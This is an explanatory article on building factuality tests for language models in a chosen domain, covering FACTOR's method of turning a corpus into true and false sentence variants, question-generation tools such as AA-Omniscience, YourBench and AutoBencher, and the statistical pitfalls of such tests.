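# Building factuality tests for language models in a chosen domain before deployment

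## What is a domain factuality test, and why run one before deployment?

A domain factuality test measures how often a language model states something false within a target domain, meaning one subject area and one kind of use, such as answering patients' questions about medicines or drafting research notes for lawyers. The test's builders start with a source corpus, a collection of trusted texts such as statutes, clinical guidelines or product manuals. They turn it into items, which are either questions with answers that the texts support or true sentences with false variants. An organisation can use the result, usually a percentage, to choose between models, decide whether the model needs documents to work from, or cancel the deployment.

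A factuality test is best run before release, because users will struggle to catch errors afterwards. *PhantomBench* (2026), a study of how models respond to questions about nonexistent concepts, notes that people rely on models in fields like healthcare and law because they lack the expertise themselves. A false answer also reads as smoothly as a true one, so users have little to help them tell the two apart.

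### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example prefix "So long and thanks for", after which an imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix, and computes new probabilities for the next token. If it picks "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. The program answers questions in the same way, by generating likely continuations of them.

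The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so "all the" gets 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Over a long passage such products become tiny, and researchers work with logarithms instead. For a passage of n tokens w₁ … wₙ,

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

is the log-probability, and

perplexity = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

measures how poorly the model predicts the passage, adjusted for length. The perplexity of "all the" is about 1.7. A model that gave probability 1 to every token that actually came next would reach 1, the best possible value. Jurafsky and Martin add that perplexities are hard to compare between models that cut text into tokens differently.

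This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. Perplexity does not measure truth either, because it averages over every token in a text, and most tokens carry grammar and style. A model can predict legal prose very well and still give the wrong year for a judgment.

### True, or only supported by a document

Factuality is whether a model's statements are true. Groundedness, which many papers call faithfulness, is whether the documents that the model received or cites support those statements, even if the documents are wrong. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that the FDA rejected the vaccine is both ungrounded and false. If the article had wrongly reported a rejection, a summary that repeated the error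 would be grounded but still false. A summary that correctly reported the approval would then be ungrounded.

If a company's support database contains an outdated refund policy, a model that answers from the database will usually repeat it. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned structured data into text, and some of the data contradicted reality. The contradiction lowered the average faithfulness rating by only 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5 with one model as judge, and by 0.177 with another. The company's system would therefore score well on a test of groundedness alone, so someone has to check the documents separately.

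The same confusion can also lead a test to reject a true answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly and adds a true detail that is missing from the short reference answer (the answer that the test treats as correct). *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) shows that a strict faithfulness criterion marks this reply as a hallucination, while a criterion of factual correctness passes it. One remedy is to record both the source and the correctness of every statement, as *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) does when testing answers about geography. This distinguishes misreadings of the supplied data from claims the model invented, which need different fixes.

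"Hallucination" commonly refers to either a false or an unsupported statement presented as fact. Jurafsky and Martin use it for text that is factually incorrect, while *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defines it by groundedness alone. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

### With documents or without

In a closed-book test, the model has no documents or search and must rely on what it learned in training. Many deployed systems instead use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents that seem relevant to the question and the model answers with their help. Success in one setting is a surprisingly poor predictor of success in the other. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) scored the same models separately on closed-book questions, on questions with a search tool,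 and on long answers that had to stay within a given document. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% on the closed-book questions and 62% on the document task. OpenAI's o3 scored 57% and 36%, so the better choice between the two depends on whether the deployed system will give the model documents to work from.

Search helps a good deal, but not evenly. Fan and colleagues put open-ended questions to models in four fields, demanded citations, and then checked whether the cited sources existed and supported the text. Their hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.5, in percent, were:

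| | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without web search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| With web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

These are rates of ungrounded output, so a true statement with a bad citation counts against the model. This probably explains part of the very high rates without search. The coding column differs in that it gives the share of whole responses that contain an invented package, function or installation command. Still, the effect of search ranges from a drop of 56 points in medicine to a slight rise in coding, so it is safest to test the configuration that users will get.

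### Why a general score is a poor guide to one domain

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 closed-book questions from six domains and scored them on an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first overall and led in law, software engineering and the humanities. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast placed sixteenth overall but seventh in science. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the overall leader still may not be the best model for a buyer's domain. A hospital relying on the overall ranking would have chosen Claude 4.1 Opus, although Grok 4 scored higher in health.

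Domains differ in how rare their facts are in training text, which affects how often a model gets them wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model's rate of erroneous output is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid statements with errors. When facts follow no pattern, as with people's birthdays, a classifier can do little better than guess unless the training text contained the fact often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach a model to decline such questions, so the result does not predict a finished product's error rate. It does indicate that testers should look for errors in rare facts that follow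 no pattern, such as dosages for uncommon diseases and the holdings of minor court cases.

Measurements agree with the theory. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and in English. They counted a fact as unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of the model's answers (usually eight per fact) were right. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language. Even for the most-read tenth of topics, the share was at least 58% for every model. Going from 12 to 31 billion parameters within one model family raised the share of known facts in Arabic only from 6.5% to 12.9%. The study did not include the strongest commercial models, which might do better.

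Differences between academic fields also support this. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that models fabricated 26.6% of references in language processing and AI, and 50.1% in structural engineering, where much of the literature requires a subscription. Coverage in the training data is a plausible explanation, though the study infers it from how the fields rank. However, in a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models struggled with obscure facts, with no clear dependence on the field itself. If that holds more widely, differences between domains such as law and medicine partly reflect how many obscure facts the work involves, and a legal test made of famous cases would miss most of the risk.

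Facts also change faster in some domains, such as law and software, than in others, such as anatomy. A model's training data stop at some date, so the model will give the old version of a statute amended a month later. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists the changing law of different countries as a reason errors in legal text are hard to detect. A software question may have no single right answer unless it specifies a version number.

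Errors also do more harm in some domains than in others. The same survey describes invented financial figures that could misdirect investment, and clinical notes in which models fabricate content most often in the planning section. A 5% error rate that is tolerable in a tool that suggests reading might be unacceptable in one that suggests drug doses.

A specialised model still needs testing. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared models given extra training on scientific text with the general models they were built from. The specialised models were less reliable in closed-book writing on five scientific fields.

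### The sampling problem

*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) identifies a weakness in measuring factuality by letting a model write freely and then checking the result. The model tends to produce high-probability statements, which are mostly common facts, so the check over-represents these and leaves rare facts nearly untested.

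Suppose, for example, that 20% of the facts in a domain are common, and that a model gets 95% of the common facts and 30% of the rare ones right. If 90% of the statements it volunteers concern common facts, about 89% of all the statements it volunteers will be correct. On a test that draws evenly on all the facts in the domain, the model will score 43%.

Muhlgay and colleagues responded with FACTOR, a method that takes facts from a chosen corpus and turns each into a choice between a true sentence and false variants. This lets the test's builder control which facts it covers. That control is useful, but the test score alone does not show a deploying organisation how accurately the model will answer its users' questions, because a corpus gives equal room to facts that nobody will ask about. If 60% of users' questions concerned common facts, the model in the example would be right 69% of the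 time. Calculating that figure requires the model's accuracy on each kind of fact and an estimate of what users will ask. Muhlgay and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary.

### Three ways of testing, and the choices behind any test

Most tests take one of three forms:

- The tester compares the probabilities that the model assigns to a true sentence and to similar false ones, and counts how often the true sentence wins.
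- The tester asks short questions, and a grader (a person or, usually, another language model) marks each reply against a reference answer.
- The tester has the model write a long answer, splits it into claims, meaning single checkable statements, and has a grader look for evidence for or against each one.

Comparing probabilities takes little compute and needs no grader, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. Short questions are easy to mark, though few users want one-word answers. Checking claims comes closest to testing what users of a chat assistant read, but it brings back the sampling problem unless the prompts push the model towards rare facts. Fan and colleagues did this by basing half of their research questions on papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

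Whichever form they choose, builders face the same decisions:

- Source corpus. An error in the corpus becomes an error in the test. Texts that were public before the model's training also carry a risk of contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data, which inflates the score.
- Items. Someone has to decide which facts to test and how hard the items should be. Jackson and colleagues deliberately selected questions that leading models found difficult. That is sensible for ranking models, but it means that their error rates overstate what an ordinary user would meet.
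- Grader. Human experts are slow and expensive, and model graders make mistakes of their own. Jackson and colleagues tried several models as graders and kept the one that agreed best with human marking.
- Scoring rule. The builder must settle what an abstention, a reply in which the model declines to answer, is worth compared with a wrong answer, and whether a wrong dose should weigh more than a wrong date.
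- Sample size. With n independent items and an observed error rate p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The closed-book part of the FACTS suite has 2,104 questions, which gives a margin of about two points either way for a model near 50%. Jackson and colleagues published only 600 of their questions, an average of 100 per domain, where the margin is nearly ten points, and they warn against drawing conclusions about single domains from that set. Rare but costly errors need far more items: 300 answers without a single mistake are still compatible with a true error rate of 1%.

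## How does FACTOR turn a body of text into a test?

FACTOR, short for Factual Assessment via Corpus Transformation, pairs each true sentence with three false variants. A model passes if it gives the true sentence the highest probability. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, so an organisation can in principle use the method on any collection of factual text. Muhlgay and colleagues used it on three collections in 2023. Their employer, AI21 Labs, has released the tests, and researchers were still using two of them in 2026.

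### From a document to four sentences

The software starts by picking one sentence from each document, skipping headlines and sentences of fewer than ten words. The chosen sentence becomes the true completion, and everything before it in the document becomes the prefix. In the paper's main example, the prefix ends with Donne's appointment in 1982 as the first Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands. The true completion is "After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985."

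Taking a single sentence per document stops one long article from dominating the test, but a company with forty long manuals gets only forty items unless it splits the manuals first. The method also depends on nearly every sentence containing a fact. Muhlgay and colleagues acknowledge that this works for knowledge-heavy texts and that sentences from other corpora need to be chosen more carefully. A support manual is full of lines like "If the problem continues, please contact our support team for further help", which have no false version worth testing.

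Next, the software works out which kinds of error the sentence allows. There are five, which the team took from an earlier classification of mistakes in machine-written summaries:

| Error type | What changes | Change to the Donne sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | who or what the sentence is about | "Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu" → "the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands" |
| Predicate | what happened | "became" → "declined the position of" |
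| Circumstance | time, place or manner | "1985" → "1987" |
| Coreference | whom a pronoun refers to | "his" and "he" → "her" and "she" |
| Link | order or cause | "After" → "Before" |

Simple language tools decide which types apply. A sentence without a pronoun, for example, cannot have a coreference error.

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, then writes the variants. For each applicable error type, it receives a prompt with worked examples, followed by the sentence and usually some of the text before it. The model must state its planned edit before writing the new sentence, which keeps the changes small. One worked example, about remixes of a Madonna song, gives the edit, "Pet Shop Boys" to "Depeche Mode", and then the whole sentence with the new name. The model writes several variants per request because in early trials this produced more variety than separate requests.

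FACTOR has no prompt for generating wrong quantities. The entity prompt rules out changes to dates and quantities, and the circumstance prompt covers only place and time. This hardly matters for a test built from Wikipedia, but a hospital would want variants with the wrong dose and would have to write a prompt for them.

Two filters then check the variants. The contradiction filter uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The model receives the original sentence and the variant, each with a little of the preceding text, and the filter keeps the variant if the model's probability of a contradiction is above 0.6. To choose this threshold, the team labelled 40 samples by hand and tried values from 0.1 to 0.9, looking for the highest precision (the share of surviving variants that really are contradictions)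 without losing more than 35% of the samples. At 0.6, the precision was 96%. That threshold removed 87.5% of the coreference errors (pronoun changes), so the team lowered it to 0.3 for those, but the filter still removed three quarters of them.

The fluency filter uses GPT-2 Small, a weak model from 2019. It drops any variant whose mean log-probability per token is more than 0.2 below that of the original sentence, or whose perplexity is more than about 22% higher. This filter was less reliable, as only 78% of the variants that passed it in the hand-labelled samples were fluent and free of internal contradictions.

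Finally, the software selects three variants for each item, from different error types where it can. Most variants change a thing (an entity error) or an action (a predicate error). In a sample the team classified by hand, these two types made up 68% of the variants from Wikipedia and 86% of those from a set of expert answers.

### How the score works

The model under test never sees the four sentences side by side. The software appends each one to the prefix separately and computes

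score(c) = log p(c | t) / |c|

where t is the prefix, c is the completion and |c| is its length in tokens. This is the mean log-probability per token, and the completion with the highest value is also the one with the lowest perplexity given the prefix. The item counts as correct if that completion is the true one. FACTOR accuracy is the percentage of correct items, and random guessing would give 25%.

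Here is a small example with invented numbers, in which every word is one token. Suppose a model gives the words of "He became Chief Justice of Nauru in 1985" the probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0000144. The natural logarithm of that is −11.15, and dividing by eight tokens gives −1.39. A variant that ends in 1987 differs only in the last word, which gets 0.08. With two more variants, the item looks like this:

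| Completion | Tokens | Log-probability | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| He became Chief Justice of Nauru in 1985 (true) | 8 | −11.15 | −1.39 |
| He became Chief Justice of Nauru in 1987 | 8 | −11.37 | −1.42 |
| He declined the position of Chief Justice of Nauru in 1985 | 11 | −15.91 | −1.45 |
| She became Chief Justice of Nauru in 1985 | 8 | −14.37 | −1.80 |

The true sentence has the highest value in the last column, so the model gets this item right, though by less than 0.03.

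Dividing by length stops the rule from favouring short sentences, but it also lets easily predicted words raise a false sentence's average. The figures for the "declined" sentence assume probabilities of 0.6 for "the" and 0.3 for "position". If these were 0.9 and 0.6, the sentence would score −1.35 and beat the true sentence. The true sentence would still have a much higher total log-probability, at −11.15 against −14.81. Some testing software uses totals. NVIDIA's *Log-Probability Evaluation*, a guide to one such tool, describes selecting the answer with the highest sum. Two FACTOR scores are therefore comparable only if both come from the same rule.

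### The three tests and the 2023 results

Muhlgay and colleagues tested 17 openly available models from three families: GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT. The smallest had 110 million parameters and the largest 66 billion. The margins of error in this table follow from the number of items:

| Test | Source corpus | Items | Best score | Best model | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-FACTOR | Wikipedia articles | 2,994 | 58.0% | GPT-NeoX-20B | ±1.8 points |
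| News-FACTOR | Reuters articles | 1,036 | 68.1% | OPT-66B | ±2.8 points |
| Expert-FACTOR | experts' questions with long answers, in fields such as medicine and law | 236 | 55.9% | OPT-30B | ±6.3 points |

These figures are old, and newer open models score higher on Wiki-FACTOR. Larger models within a family generally did better. OPT-30B outscored OPT-66B on the expert test, but that may well be noise because the test has only 236 items. The expert test is the closest of the three to what a hospital or law firm would need, but it is too small to distinguish models a few points apart.

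OPT models scored highest on news and GPT-Neo models on Wikipedia, which the paper attributes to their different training data.

None of the models had trained on the texts used to build the tests, so scores far above 25% must have another explanation. The paper suggests that other documents in the training data may have contained the same facts, or that the prefix may have given the answer away. The researchers suspect that hints in the prefix explain the higher scores on news, because the start of an article about a single event reveals a good deal about what comes next. They did not measure how much each contributed. A high score on this kind of corpus could partly reflect a model's ability to infer the answer from the prefix.

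The researchers also tested the GPT-Neo and OPT models with retrieval. Every eight tokens, the software ran a keyword search using the last 32 tokens as the query and placed a matching Wikipedia document before the model's input. The search excluded the articles under test, so any help had to come from related ones. Accuracy on Wiki-FACTOR rose for every model. An organisation can use the same procedure to compare a model with and without its document store, if it excludes each test item's source document from the search. Otherwise the model can copy the true sentence.

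### Where FACTOR and perplexity disagree

Retrieval produced smaller relative gains on FACTOR than an earlier study had found in perplexity with the same technique, though that study used different texts. The gap makes sense because perplexity averages over every token, while the result on a FACTOR item depends mainly on the few words that differ among its four sentences.

Across the 17 models the two measures mostly agreed. Muhlgay and colleagues compared Wiki-FACTOR accuracy with perplexity on 300 of the same Wikipedia articles and found a high correlation. The clearest exception is a pair of models of very different sizes:

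| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Wiki-FACTOR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 7.4 | 53.5% |
| OPT-66B | 7.6 | 57.7% |

Someone choosing by perplexity would have picked GPT-J-6B. But OPT-66B's 4.2-point lead in accuracy is too large to be chance with 2,994 items, and people who marked free text from both models also found OPT-66B more accurate. The paper's other example is weaker. GPT-Neo-2.7B had clearly better perplexity than OPT-2.7B (9.0 against 10.1) but was 0.3 points behind in accuracy, which is well within the margin of error. Still, its better perplexity brought no gain in accuracy. I would not conclude much from two pairs about how often this happens, but they are enough to make perplexity a risky basis for choosing a model.

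### Weak points in the design

A variant meant to be false can still be true. This can happen when the source document is wrong, because the contradiction filter only compares sentences with each other and doesn't check them against the facts. It can also happen when the variant is compatible with the original sentence. In the Madonna example, the prompt treats a remix by Depeche Mode as contradicting one by the Pet Shop Boys, but the text mentions numerous remixes and doesn't rule out both. Annotators found few bad variants in samples from the three tests. The risk is probably greater in a field like medicine, where several drugs may treat the same condition, so a new domain needs its own check.

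A model may also be able to recognise the false sentences without knowing the facts. The variants are machine edits of sentences written by people, and such edits can leave traces in the wording. The fluency filter removes the worst cases but allows a variant to score up to 0.2 per token below the original, and much smaller differences can decide an item, as in the example above. Scoring the four sentences without the prefix would help check for this problem, but neither the paper nor its appendices report doing so.

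Researchers have long used checks of this kind on other datasets. In SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, a model has to judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. If it succeeds with the hypothesis alone, the wording contains clues to the answer. But failure doesn't prove that there are no clues. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) added trivial patterns from the premise, and a hypothesis-only model then solved 15% of the examples that had seemed free of clues. A high score without the full input is also only a warning that models may rely on such clues. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found that models given the full input made real use of it, even though the datasets contained clues that would have let them ignore part of it.

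With FACTOR, a check that removes the prefix would be harder to interpret, because a model might already know who became Chief Justice of Nauru. A score above 25% would therefore not prove that the wording gives away the answer. Running the pipeline on documents about invented people and places would make the check clearer, because no model could know those facts. A score above 25% without the prefix would then have to come from the wording.

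The prefix can also reveal that a variant is false. In the entity variant of the Donne sentence, Donne finishes a term as Queen's Representative and then becomes Queen's Representative. A careful reader who has never heard of Donne would reject it, so items like this test reading more than knowledge. Muhlgay and colleagues wanted variants to be logical and self-consistent to make them harder to eliminate, but their definitions of the error types allow a variant to contradict the prefix.

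Probabilities also depend on things other than truth, such as how common a word is. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) measured how well various scores separate true from false statements, using 48,680 statements in eight languages. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random true statement gets a better score than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Perplexity's AUROC was 0.72 in English but 0.58 in Thai and 0.56 in Hindi.

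To reduce the influence of wording, Srey and colleagues hold the statement fixed and change the text in front of it:

evidence(y) = log p(y | introduced as factual) − log p(y | introduced as non-factual)

A rare name lowers both terms, so most of its effect cancels out. This raised the English figure to 0.78 and the average over the eight languages from 0.64 to 0.69. More than a fifth of random English pairs would still be ranked in the wrong order. FACTOR's task is easier because it compares nearly identical sentences, but the words that differ can still be more or less common. This is a source of error for a tester who wants to know what the model has learned. It may not matter to a tester interested in what the model will write, because a model that prefers a famous wrong name is likely to write it. The low figures for Thai and Hindi are a reason for caution about any test of this type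 outside the major European languages.

The most important limitation for deployment is that a model can give a true sentence a higher probability than the false alternatives and still be unlikely to write it. In the invented example, the model gave 1985 a probability of 0.1 and 1987 a probability of 0.08. It got the item right, but when writing freely it would put something other than 1985 there nine times out of ten. Muhlgay and colleagues found the same gap when they had OPT-66B continue sentences from the point of the edit. Even where the model had ranked the true version highest, only 46.6% of the continuations that addressed the fact were correct. A FACTOR accuracy of 58% therefore does not mean that 58% of what the model writes is true.

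### Later uses and newer models

Later work has used the ready-made tests mainly to evaluate decoding methods, the procedures that turn a model's internal scores into the next token. In the Google Research article *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) describe FACTOR as one of two common factuality benchmarks for multiple-choice questions. They present a method called SLED. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and software can read a prediction from each. SLED adjusts the final prediction using those of the earlier layers, while an older method, DoLa, contrasts the final layer with a single earlier one.

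The paper behind this method, by Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), *SLED*, now includes Wiki-FACTOR scores for models released in 2025. Among them is Google's Gemma 3, in both its base version, which has completed only the first stage of training, and its instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow requests. With ordinary decoding, the accuracies in percent were:

| Gemma 3 size (parameters) | Base | Instruction-tuned |
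|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 47.8 | 37.2 |
| 4 billion | 58.8 | 50.2 |
| 12 billion | 66.7 | 59.1 |
| 27 billion | 72.0 | 66.0 |

Accuracy still rises with size, but the instruction-tuned versions, which are the ones people actually use, score 6 to 11 points lower than the base models. Instruction tuning probably shifts the model's probabilities away from encyclopedia-style prose more than it erases knowledge, since the tuned versions beat the base models at every size on the main single-answer measure of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. The drop also varies by model, and Mixtral, another open model, lost only about one point. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 41.1%, below the 46.3% that the much smaller GPT-Neo-2.7B reached in the original study. A chat model's low FACTOR score may therefore reflect the test's format more than the model's factual knowledge.

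Comparisons with the 2023 figures are uncertain because this later work uses the evaluation procedure from the DoLa project. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) uses it too. The paper describes comparing the log-likelihoods of the four completions and does not mention dividing by length. It reports a News-FACTOR score of 62.8% for LLaMA-65B, while OPT-66B, an older and generally weaker model, scored 68.1% in 2023. A difference in scoring could explain why LLaMA-65B's result is lower.

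Sakai and colleagues also report 75.9% on news for Mistral-7B, a newer model with about a ninth of LLaMA-65B's parameters. On Wiki-FACTOR the order is reversed, and LLaMA-65B scores 72.1% to Mistral-7B's 60.6%. The news articles have been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them.

The decoding experiments show how sensitive the score is to technical settings. Zhang and colleagues found that DoLa reduced the accuracy of Gemma-7B, an earlier Google model, from 60.4% to 36.1% on Wiki-FACTOR. Sakai and colleagues found that it raised accuracy from 60.5% to 63.3%, but they restricted which earlier layers DoLa could use, while Zhang and colleagues allowed all of them. For the 12-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3, DoLa lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 7.3%, while SLED raised it to about 74%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so 7.3% means that the altered probabilities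 systematically favoured the false sentences. Gains in ranking fixed sentences may also not carry over to free writing, which Sakai and colleagues list as the next thing to test.

All the models in these studies are open, so anyone can compute their probabilities. Commercial services may not return probabilities, or may return them only for text the model generates, whereas FACTOR needs them for sentences the tester supplies. There appear to be no published FACTOR scores for closed commercial models, or for any model released in 2026. A tester could instead show a closed model all four sentences and ask which one is true, but this differs from normal use, in which users don't supply the right answer. An organisation that plans to deploy a closed model will usually have to ask it questions and mark its answers.

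## How are questions and answers generated from a domain's documents?

Testing a closed model by asking it questions takes hundreds or thousands of questions with reference answers, and few organisations have experts with the time to write them. Software can write most of these questions and answers in one of two ways. A language model can read real documents and write questions about them, which produces realistic questions, but some of the reference answers will be wrong. Alternatively, a program can generate both the documents and the questions from invented facts. Every reference answer is then certain to be correct, but the documents are artificial.

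### Questions from real documents: AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a good example of the first approach at full scale. Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published it in November 2025. Its 6,000 closed-book questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. The team chose economically important domains (together they account for 44% of US wages) where people increasingly use language models and the work depends on exact facts.

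The team used official documentation and well-recognised primary and secondary sources, in their latest versions where possible. They favoured facts that had recently become public. This puts models with older training data at a slight disadvantage, but fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information first published in 2025.

An agent then writes the questions. An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly to carry out a series of steps, and in this case the model is OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent drafts questions from a source text and then revises or discards any that break these rules:

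- Only an expert in the field would know the answer.
- There is exactly one correct answer, and the question includes any context it needs, such as a software version.
- The question concerns the subject and not the source, so page numbers and publication details are out. Law is an exception, because lawyers do need to know particular sections of a statute.
- The answer is short and exact, such as a name, date or number, and the question states the format.

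One draft question, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", had many correct answers, so the agent changed it to "Which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" The Privy Council is the highest court of appeal for some Commonwealth countries and British territories. Another draft, "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?", made sense only to someone looking at the page with the example, so the agent changed it to "What JavaScript error type is thrown when using the delete operator on super.prop?"

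The agent discards draft questions that it cannot repair. It discarded one about how much the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a copper price of 70 cents per pound because the question has no single answer. It discarded another about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified because that tests knowledge of a web page, not of Python.

The team's preference for questions that leading models find difficult also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, an effect the paper does not discuss. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong reference answer, and that models answer 70% of the other 970 correctly. Discarding every question that the models get right leaves 291 sound questions and nearly all of the 30 flawed ones, because a correct reply to a flawed question is marked wrong. The share of flawed questions rises from 3% to about 9%.

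Jackson and colleagues mention manual review but give no human-measured error rate for their items, so readers can't tell how many of the 6,000 reference answers are wrong. Some flawed questions got through, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists corrections to ambiguous and erroneous questions among the changes in version 1.1. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that using GPT-5 for all the writing, filtering and revising could favour models from the same family, and they suggest using several writer models in future.

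Models from three different laboratories shared the lead across the six domains. With an average of 1,000 questions per domain, the margin of error for a model's accuracy in one domain is about three points, so very narrow leads could be due to chance. The team ran some models ten times and their scores barely changed, which rules out randomness in a model's answers as a source of noise. A different selection of questions could still change the scores.

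### Tools for an organisation's own documents

An organisation could build an agent like this for its own field, but there are also open tools that do much of the work. *YourBench* (2025) describes one that takes any collection of documents and returns a test:

1. The tool converts PDF files, Word files and web pages to plain text, and a vision model describes the images.
2. It cuts each document into chunks, starting a new one where the meaning shifts or the chunk would get too long. It also joins some randomly chosen chunks, for questions that need information from several places.
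3. Several language models each receive a chunk and a summary of the whole document. They write questions, answers, and word-for-word quotations that support the answers.
4. A filter checks that the quotations really occur in the chunk.
5. A second filter removes near-duplicates, keeping one question from each group.

For a question with N quotations, the filter in step 4 computes

score = (1/N) × Σ match(quotationᵢ, chunk)

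where the match is 1 for an exact copy and falls as the wording diverges. The tool keeps the question if the score is above 0.85. With one exact quotation and one that matches at 0.6, the score would be 0.8 and the question would go. This catches invented quotations, but it can't catch a wrong answer next to a genuine one. If a shop's policy allows 30 days for refunds but only 14 for sale items, a question about sale items could carry the answer "30 days", quote the policy perfectly and pass.

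The duplicate filter treats two questions as duplicates if the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) is above 0.9. Each remaining question gets a weight equal to the size of its group of duplicates, so a subject that many of the writer models generated questions about counts for more. These weights reflect the questions language models tend to generate, which may differ from what customers ask. An organisation with records of past enquiries would do better to set the weights from those.

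Twenty trained annotators rated 2,000 of the questions for quality, and each question received three ratings. On average, about 85% were valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the supplied text alone. The rate depended on which model wrote the questions. OpenAI's o3 mini reached 96%, but its questions were the least varied. Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the most varied questions and reached 81%. DeepSeek V3 did well on both validity and variety, with 90% of its questions valid.

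The criteria behind these figures covered the questions but not whether the reference answers were correct, so fewer than 85% of the items may be fully sound. Even 15% of bad items can cause most of the measured error. If a model gets 5% of the valid questions wrong, and the grader marks every reply to an invalid question as wrong, the measured error rate will be about 19%. An organisation should therefore have someone who knows the documents check the items before it relies on the measured error rate.

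The tool's suggested scoring method is also a poor fit, because judge models pick the better of two systems' answers, which produces a ranking rather than an error rate. The tool can instead write multiple-choice questions, which give a percentage score. In that format, it reproduced the average ranking of models on MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, for less than $15.

### Searching for weak spots

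*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to look for topics on which another model does badly. The user names a broad field such as history. The writer model, GPT-4 in the experiments, proposes five topics, finds Wikipedia articles on each and consults them to write 50 questions per topic. The model under test answers without the articles. The writer model then gets the tested model's accuracy on each topic and uses it to propose harder topics. The cycle runs eight times.

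Without some restriction, such a search would end in trivia. Li and colleagues therefore keep only topics whose Wikipedia article has had at least 500,000 views. From the topics that remain, the software picks the one with the highest value of

J = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separation

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model on that topic, and separation is how much the models' accuracies vary. Novelty is high when results on existing tests don't predict how the models rank. The weights, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 10, bring the three terms to a similar scale. A run costs about $15.

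The search greatly raises the error rate. On history exams written by people, the best model got 10% of the questions wrong. On AutoBencher's history questions, the figure was 26% without the feedback loop and 44% with it. As with AA-Omniscience, such figures overstate the errors that ordinary users would meet. For its $15, an organisation gets a list of topics to examine. One of Google's Gemini models, for instance, ranked sixth on average in economics but sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. A company could run the same search on its own manuals, replacing page views with the number of enquiries about each topic.

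Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, found errors in 5% of Li and colleagues' items overall, including 3% in mathematics and economics, 6.7% in history and 7.2% in science. The true rates may be somewhat higher, since such workers are rarely specialists. Among the paper's randomly drawn examples, one question is about what happened to ammonoids, a group of extinct sea animals, during the Permian-Triassic extinction, but the reference answer describes something that happened 10 million years before it.

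### Starting from users' questions and checking every item

A test can also start from existing questions instead of documents. For the closed-book part of the FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues at Google collected questions that many users had shown an interest in, favouring less common topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an answer to each using a search tool. The team kept questions if Wikipedia supported the answer and five strong open models all failed to answer correctly without search.

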